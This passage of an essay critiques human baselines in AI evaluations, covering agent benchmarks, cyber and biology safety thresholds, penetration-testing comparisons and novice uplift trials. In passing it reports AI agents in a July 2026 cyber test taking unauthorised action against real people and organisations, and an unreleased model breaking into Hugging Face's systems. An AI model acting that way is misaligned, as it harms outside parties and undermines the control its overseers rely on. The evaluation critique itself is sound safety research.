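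The gap of 0.04 is roughly what a person added to the model, so it doesn't show that people and AI are nearly equal. Both people scored 0.99 at checking invoices against contracts, where the agent averaged 0.72, but the agent did better than either person at producing slides, with an average of 0.70.

The comparison has problems even as a measure of what people add. The people's assistant ran in Claude Code, while the agent ran in a harness that the benchmark's developers built. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.1% on the benchmark's main measure in Claude Code and at most 55.7% in the developers' harness, so some of the human advantage may come from better software. However, Claude Code used two to three times as many tokens in that run, and the developers' harness did slightly better when the two used about the same number. The agent's average may also be too high, because it covers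 three successful builds and leaves out any that failed completely.

People did make a clear difference in finding out what the client wanted. A simulated business user revealed details only when asked. The human participants uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone and 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models. Systems that uncovered more requirements also tended to build better agents, but mainly because stronger models were better at both.

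The human baseline in this benchmark is an engineer with an AI assistant. Adding a group of engineers without one would separate what the person can do, what the model can do and what each adds to the other. These engineers might not finish in four hours, so they would probably need a longer limit. A limit that stops people before they have a working product would again favor whichever side is faster.

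## Should a test for dangerous capabilities remove the AI's advantages?

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. An action cap made AlphaStar's matches fairer, but a similar limit in a safety test could hide a dangerous capability.

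### Why evaluators might leave the advantages in

The argument has four premises:

1. The test should show what people could do with the model, or what it could do by itself, once it is in use.
2. An attacker would keep the model's speed, its direct access to data, and as many parallel copies as they could pay for.
3. Taking any of these away could turn a success into a failure.
4. A model that fails under human conditions could therefore still be dangerous in use.

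Evaluators therefore shouldn't slow a model down or restrict it to one copy just to match a person. They can still learn from a restricted test if the model passes, since it would probably do at least as well without the restrictions, but they learn little if it fails.

Premise 2 is only partly true. An attacker who uses a company's public service has to get past filters that evaluators often switch off, and a real target may have defenders that the test leaves out. An attacker who has stolen the model faces no filters. Evaluators therefore need to decide which attacker the test is meant to represent and match the conditions that attacker would face, including the obstacles.

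The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives them access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters. Testing models this way can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A sealed network would reduce that risk without slowing the model down, but the model could no longer look things up online, as a copy used by an attacker could.

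### Why the human side matters too

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous once it matches human experts. If the experts in the test had too little time, lacked their usual tools or had little reason to try hard, the model could match them without being as good as a working expert, and the developer would call it expert-level too early.

That mistake has practical consequences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability. The company won't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on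 Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. If a weak human baseline had led to measures like these, security teams would have waited unnecessarily for a useful tool.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning, but thresholds can lose credibility by failing to trigger too. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quoted a critic who said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the following month that the company was rewriting the framework.

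### Comparing the cost of the two errors

Missing a dangerous capability usually does more harm than wrongly reporting one, because a developer can lift unnecessary safeguards in a later update, but nobody can undo a successful attack or recall a stolen model.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *L* the expected loss if the developer wrongly treats it as safe, and *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth having when

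*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. OpenAI's decision to act on Astra because it could not rule out the capability fits this reasoning. However, models near this threshold usually won't have the capability. The developer can protect its credibility by saying "we can't rule this out" and reserving "expert-level" for models that have beaten a strong baseline.

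Elicitation also matters at least as much as the human baseline because underestimating a model's danger is worse than overestimating it. A model looks more dangerous than it is if the experts score ten points too low, and safer than it is if poor prompts or tools lower its own score by ten points. When both happen, the errors may cancel out, and the developer reaches the right conclusion by luck.

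Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public log of changes to its safety policy that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability, and began to track such gaps.

### Which comparison does each threshold need?

Some safety frameworks mention human experts but don't require testing the AI against them. The first four rows below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's announcement about Astra gives the cybersecurity threshold, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the self-improvement threshold.

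| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background | Such people with the model against similar people without it |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Let a well-funded team manage without a world-leading specialist | A team with the model against a team with the specialist |
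| Anthropic, AI research: replacing staff | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | The model against the whole research staff |
| Anthropic, AI research: faster progress | Contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Progress now against the pace expected without much AI help |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack from a general goal | None, since the task itself is the standard |
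| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Act as a "superhuman" research scientist, or bring about a new generation of models much faster | The model against the best scientists, or progress now against past progress |

In the row on novel weapons, Anthropic limits the team without the model to AI no better than the best models of 2023. The fixed year matters because if developers compared each model only with its predecessor, every step might look small even after the total change had become dangerous.

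To replace a research staff, a model must choose what to work on and notice when a project is failing, as well as solve set problems. A few hours of machine-learning engineering, as in RE-Bench, can't test that judgment. The model should be compared with people working as they do now, with AI tools. It should also be free to use many copies and a large budget, because the test is meant to show whether the company could manage without its researchers. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, Anthropic's factor of five allows up to $10,000 of computing a day for that person's share of the work.

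The other AI research threshold needs no human test-takers, but someone has to measure progress. Anthropic gives an example in which, over a year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it did not mean doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than new staff or more computers, caused much of the speed-up.

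Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, mostly state a conclusion about the staff comparison:

- Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 "well below the capability level of our human engineers", and said that outside testing by METR was consistent with this.
- Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.
- Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 "well below" its researchers and engineers. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

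The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 use nearly the same words, so readers can't tell from them whether the gap narrowed between the two releases. In February 2026, before either release, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The trend would be easier to see if the company gave each new model the same set of staff projects and had the results scored by people who didn't know who had done the work.

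OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has a similar problem. The essay criticising it points out that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement" in a measurable way, and that the system card for GPT-5.5 lists no outside evaluators for this category. It also argues that the threshold is too permissive because it requires what the essay puts at a five-times speed-up, compared with Anthropic's two. It suggests halting when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. That threshold would be clearer, but METR's measurements are already uncertain at much shorter time horizons.

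OpenAI's system card (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI needed no human baseline to reach this conclusion, because the threshold does not depend on whether a professional could have done the same work.

### Ten professionals on a university network

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems and report the weaknesses. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten of these professionals and several AI agents test a real university's computer-science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The university had approved the test, and its staff fixed the flaws before publication.

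The researchers asked each professional for at least ten hours' work over four days and paid them a flat $2,000. They also built a new harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives jobs to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. They let it work in parallel, with up to eight agents running at once.

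Each valid flaw earned points for severity (*W*), from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, plus points for how hard it was to find (*D*) and to exploit (*E*):

- Exploited: *W* + *D* + *E*
- Confirmed but not exploited: *W* + *D* − 0.2*E*

A critical flaw with a difficulty of 3 on both scales was therefore worth 14 points if the tester exploited it and 10.4 if they only confirmed it. This rule affected the ranking. One professional had 13 valid findings and the highest total for severity, but apparently left most of the flaws unexploited and came fourth.

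Fifteen entrants found at least one valid flaw. The table shows the winner, both versions of ARTEMIS, and two older harnesses running the same model as the second version.

| Rank | Entrant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
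| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

With the ARTEMIS harness, GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals. It outscored two with Codex and none with CyAgent. With two other harnesses it found nothing, because one refused the task and the other stalled. An evaluator who tried only CyAgent would have reported that GPT-5 was worse than every professional in the study.

Short puzzles would not have shown how much the harness matters. On Cybench, a set of self-contained security problems, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The harness mattered much more in a ten-hour search of a large network, partly because the older harnesses stopped early. Codex ran for under 20 minutes and CyAgent for just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time.

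Lin and colleagues also chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. With hints, it found each flaw at least once. Its main difficulty was apparently noticing a weakness rather than exploiting it. Success with a hint is relevant to whether a model could help an attacker who already knows where to look, but it doesn't show that the model can attack "without human intervention", as OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

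The human side of the comparison also had weaknesses. A penetration test usually takes one to two weeks, so ten hours may have cut the professionals off before they could follow up their best leads. The flat fee gave them no financial reason to find more flaws. The professional who finished first had studied the network from outside before the official start. Ten people are also too few to estimate how the average professional would do.

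Differences in the tools each side used hurt ARTEMIS in one case and helped it in another. ARTEMIS could not easily use programs that need a mouse and a screen, and it missed a critical flaw behind such an interface that 80% of the professionals found. On an older server, the professionals gave up when their browsers would not load its page, but ARTEMIS got in with a text command. Giving ARTEMIS a working browser would make the comparison fairer and improve the safety test, because an attacker could add one.

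Neither the people nor the agents faced active defenders. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. On a defended network, people and agents might be caught at very different rates, which could change the ranking. The study supports the narrower claim that a well-built agent can compete with strong professionals for ten hours when nobody is trying to stop either of them.

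Lin and colleagues' abstract mentions a second-place finish and a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the version of ARTEMIS that finished second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version finished seventh.

### Was the CAI agent really 11 times as fast as people?

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, built an agent framework called CAI and tested it on 54 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) reported in *CAI* that the framework was 11 times as fast as people overall and up to 3,600 times as fast on specific tasks. The company had an interest in its own framework doing well, and it also chose the challenges.

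It compared CAI with the fastest person on each challenge. Many of the human times are "first blood" times from the training site Hack The Box, which record how long it took for anyone to solve a challenge. This can be a very demanding standard when thousands of people are racing. But if the time is measured from the challenge's release, it includes any hours when nobody was working on the challenge.

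The figures suggest that this happened. Three puzzles that the site rates "very easy" have human times of about 55, 55 and 116 hours, and the first two differ by exactly one minute. The best human solvers are unlikely to have worked for days on beginners' puzzles. A fourth puzzle has a human time of ten seconds, which seems likely to be too short.

Those three puzzles account for 64% of all the human time in the comparison. The robotics challenges account for another 24%, and their total human time is exactly three and a half days, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement.

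| Challenges included | Human time | CAI time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 355 hours | 31.3 hours | 11 |
| Without the three "very easy" puzzles | 128 hours | 31.2 hours | 4.1 |
| Without the robotics challenges either | 44 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.4 |

Dividing total times gives the longest recorded times the most weight. On the 18 short Hack The Box puzzles that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list separately, the ratio of the totals is 346, but the median ratio is about 4.5. On 11 larger tasks, which require taking over a whole practice computer, CAI was slower than the fastest person on ten of them and took about 1.7 times as long in total. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that people compete much harder on these larger tasks, which makes them the more realistic comparison.

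People could also step in to guide CAI, so its times are not purely those of an AI, and for each challenge the company reported the best combination of model and agent design. The claim that CAI was 156 times cheaper has the same problem as the time comparison, because it counts every hour of human time at about $49, including any hours in which nobody was working.

Live contests are better evidence because everyone starts together. In one with 20 challenges, CAI solved 19, came first among the AI teams and finished in the top 20 overall, although the company stopped it after three hours. In a larger contest, CAI was 22nd when the company stopped it, also after three hours, and it finished 859th of 8,129 teams because the others kept going. These results suggest that CAI was fast and capable, but they fall far short of showing that it was thousands of times faster than people.

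The abstract of *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless repeats the largest number. It describes CAI as performing at expert level while "operating 3,600× faster than humans", but omits the earlier qualification that this applied to specific tasks. Anyone who used that figure to set a safety threshold would be relying on the result from one puzzle, which people may have left alone for two days.

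### Expert-level tasks at the AI Security Institute

AISI grades many of its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*, models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. That year, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that requires up to ten years' experience.

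Models have improved quickly since then. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives these average pass rates on the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced set:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

A label such as "expert-level" describes the task, so a pass rate of 71.4% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 beats 71.4% of experts, or even the average expert. Experts would fail some of the tasks too, especially outside their own specialities. If a group of experts attempted the same tasks within a set time, these scores could be compared with theirs.

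AISI also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, using human experts' times and requiring an 80% success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded this trend.

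These estimates assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A fixed limit makes it easier to compare models over time, but a well-funded attacker wouldn't have to keep to it, so the horizons may understate what a model could do in practice. The time a task takes people is also a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

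AISI's simulated networks test longer attacks, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculates that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. If so, companies have good reason to keep hiring penetration testers, but the comparison is much less reassuring about misuse. A criminal may not find an expert willing to help, and can rerun an unreliable model after it fails, although each failed attempt on a defended network might alert someone.

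## What do expert baselines in biology and chemistry tests show?

Evaluators can't ask anyone to make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, so most use written questions about laboratory work and compare the model's score with trained biologists' scores. A few have instead tested people in a laboratory, on permitted tasks that need some of the same skills.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

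The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, tests knowledge of how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), many of its 322 questions came from problems these virologists had met in their own experiments. The question writers tried to avoid anything a search engine could answer. eWeek adds that experts checked the answers and that some questions include pictures of real laboratory situations.

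Each expert who took the test got questions from their own sub-field, excluding any they had helped to write or review. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reported that experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. When compared with each expert on the questions that expert was given, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Among older models, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and o1 89%.

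This baseline is stronger than many because each person answered questions matched to their own field. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, by contrast, generalist doctors faced cases from every branch of medicine.

### What "outperforms virologists" means

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between o3 and the experts. Each question lists several statements, from four to ten in the format Zhang's team describes, and test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they get a question with *n* statements right with probability *q*^*n*.

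The table applies this to the published scores as if every question had five statements. The two Claude scores come from *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who took the test | VCT score | Statements judged correctly, if *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 22.1% | 74% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 89% |

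On these assumptions, o3 misjudged about 15 statements in every 100 and the experts about 26. That is a clear lead, but calling o3 "twice as accurate" would be misleading. The last column is only a rough guide because real questions vary in length and mistakes tend to cluster.

The test supports a claim about the ability to give advice. Someone who writes to a virologist for help with a failed experiment is unlikely to get even half an hour of their time, so the time limit seems reasonable for testing this. It is a poor match for how virologists solve their own problems, because they can ask a colleague, look at the cells again or repeat the experiment with one thing changed. The test also required no laboratory work from the experts or the models, and being able to recognize contaminated cells doesn't show that someone can avoid contaminating them.

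Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went much further in the AI Frontiers article. They argued that publicly available AI virologists raise the risk of a biological attack "by orders of magnitude", because a few hundred people from top virology programmes had the relevant skills before and hundreds of millions can now consult a chatbot. This follows only if advice was the main thing the others lacked. If most of them would fail at the lab work however good their instructions were, the number of capable people would grow far less.

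Their point about thresholds is stronger. They warned that companies were starting to set the threshold for concern so high that a real virologist would fall below it. Someone who scores 22% on the VCT may be fully able to do dangerous work, so a model can warrant concern without outscoring the experts.

### LAB-Bench and other tests with expert scores

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of a biologist's working day. Its questions involve searching the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, and working with DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, asks test-takers to find the fault in a laboratory procedure, much as the VCT does. Hendrycks and Hiscott compared models with experts on ProtocolQA and two other tests in spring 2025:

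| Test | What it covers | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Fixing virology experiments | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing common laboratory procedures | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| BioLP-bench | Fixing common laboratory procedures | 38% | 34% (o4-mini) |
| WMDP | Theory relevant to weapons | 60% | About 87% (o1) |

The same model was far ahead of experts on one troubleshooting test and level with them on another. Models may be particularly good at virology, but the VCT's scoring also magnifies small differences, and the two tests' baselines came from different experts. The description "expert-level at troubleshooting" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

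Another weakness of LAB-Bench is that some of its questions are online in full. A few participants in Zhang's study found them while searching and were asked not to look at the answers. A model could also have been trained on them.

*LABBench2* (2026), the harder successor to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, replaces multiple choice with open answers and makes models find the right paper or file themselves. Depending on the model, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Comparing these lower scores with the old human scores would be misleading, because people would probably do worse on the new questions too.

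### Results from the 2026 system cards

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57.4% on the VCT, more than two and a half times the experts' average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, also places its model, Beam, among the best on the test. Beam's developers used only the text questions, leaving out the 172 of 279 that need pictures, and they give an expert score of 21.1% for the text subset. They warn against treating the result as a score on the full test. This is good practice because a model that reads text well may be poor at judging a photograph of a culture dish.

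Once models are this far ahead of experts, the expert score is of little use for judging how much more dangerous the next model is. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could replace rare specialists need harder comparisons. In one such task, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos Preview had to predict what a biological sequence does. According to *Section 2*, its average result was above the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning for biology, and it was the first model to come close to the best of them.

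In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's separate judgement about novel weapons and noted that this judgement depended heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations take longer to repeat for each new model than a written test, which takes hours.

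### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can only interpret an expert score if they know who the experts were and how they took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria, and gives partial credit for a minimum and full credit for more. Its requirements for baselines come to this:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
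|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications, including the field in which they are expert | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |
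| No human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the model's score | Support for the reason, and the main uncertainties in the alternative |

A developer can reasonably leave out a human baseline if obtaining one would be illegal, unsafe or too expensive, or if it would be uninformative, for instance because earlier models already score far above experts. A panel of specialists might instead agree in advance which scores would worry them. Comparing a model only with its predecessors is weaker, because small improvements from one model to the next can add up.

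All of this must appear in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's developers published it elsewhere. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full credit for carefully describing a weak baseline, such as one based on three graduate students who were tired when tested.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting those it met partially. It did give confidence intervals for the VCT, which the OpenAI and Anthropic reports did not. It lacked:

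- human expert scores, since it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models
- an example question from each test
- full details of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance
- a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion

None of the three reports provided the last three items. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, it showed the model ahead of experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The original chart showed only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

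Reed and colleagues acknowledge that even the corrected chart compared scores from different versions of the VCT. The experts took the usual version, which requires choosing every true statement, while Google gave its model an easier version with one correct answer per question. The difference in format therefore explains part of the model's lead on that test.

OpenAI also used the easier format, which hid o3's improvement over the older o1. Both models scored 59% on the VCT in OpenAI's report, but when SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The question sets differed slightly, but the easier format had probably stopped separating strong models.

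### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

An *uplift study* compares people who have an AI system with people who don't. It needs no experts, and if the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, differences in skill and motivation should roughly even out. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons calls for this comparison.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. After that, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

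For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

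The preregistered main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. Four people with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.759), and the ratio of the first rate to the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

The secondary results mostly favoured the group with models:

- Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks. The clearest case was keeping cells alive, at 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059).
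- Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025).
- It succeeded with the cells about six days sooner.
- More of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

The p-value of 0.025 for regular attenders is modest evidence because it comes from one of several comparisons. The results for intermediate steps are more persuasive because they are in the same direction across tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the data.

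The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Its planners had expected 18.8% of people to complete the three tasks without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is good evidence against the enormous effect some people feared from these models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

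### Novices answering questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (a data company), SecureBio and elsewhere tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, typically each did one longer task under one of these two conditions.

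Language models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about three and a half.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
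| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models did better than the experts, but the conditions were unequal. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, at least three times as long as the experts, and the experts had no AI. The comparison fits the claim that novices with a model and more time can answer as well as experts with neither. Giving the experts 90 minutes per question, and then a model as well, would show how much of the difference comes from the extra time and how much from the model.

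Ten people is also a very small sample, even though they answered many questions. Some participants had already tested or prompted language models, which most novices would not have done.

Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with models. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5%, and novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices apparently ignored good answers or asked poor questions, so their results understate what a user who trusted the best model could score. But on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%.

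### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks explain the difference better than the models do, because both studies ran in 2025 and offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A novice can paste a written test question into a model and copy out the answer, but in a laboratory they have to turn the answer into hand movements, notice when something looks wrong and describe it well enough to get useful help. Forty per cent of the people with models in Hong's study never uploaded a picture. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows how to do things that are hard to put into words.

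The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA task, they often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have spotted these mistakes, so a model that is useful to specialists can be less useful to beginners.

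Another reason is how well people could do without AI. In Hong's trial, 55.3% of the internet group kept their cells alive, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by at most 1.8. The internet group in Zhang's study got about one VCT question in twenty right, so a far larger multiple was possible. With five statements per question, random guessing would score about 3%.

One task in Zhang's study, a long virology exercise, supports this explanation. All participants received the key scientific paper, and those without models scored 58.2%, against 53.4% for those with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models help mainly with finding information, so they added little once everyone had the paper. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

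The two findings are compatible. Models helped novices give much better answers on written tests. In the laboratory, they seem to have helped people start and get further, but had no detectable effect on how many finished. Written tests are therefore good evidence of a model's knowledge, but they can overstate how much that knowledge helps a beginner in the laboratory.

### Later models

Hong and colleagues warn, with good reason, against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. GPT-5 became available only in about the last two weeks of the trial. Models have since improved on the VCT, from 43.8% for o3 to 57.4% for Mythos Preview, and specialised biology systems make fewer of the sequence errors that held people back in the DNA task. Users are also getting more practice with AI.

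Anthropic's trials support the same conclusion. In a virology uplift trial that *Section 2* summarises, people helped by Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people helped by Claude Opus 4.6. These error counts can't be converted into success rates at a laboratory bench, though. If most novices fail because they lack manual skill, better advice may help only a little until models can watch people work and correct them, or operate the equipment themselves.

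The trial also left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The trial measured an average, but misuse would need only one unusually capable or persistent person. Neither heavier use of the models nor prior biology experience clearly changed how much the models helped, but the trial was too small to show much about the best performers.

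Repeating it with current models would be the most direct way to find out. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number, because more people would finish. A third group, trained for several weeks to use the models, would help to separate the models' limits from beginners' inexperience in prompting them.
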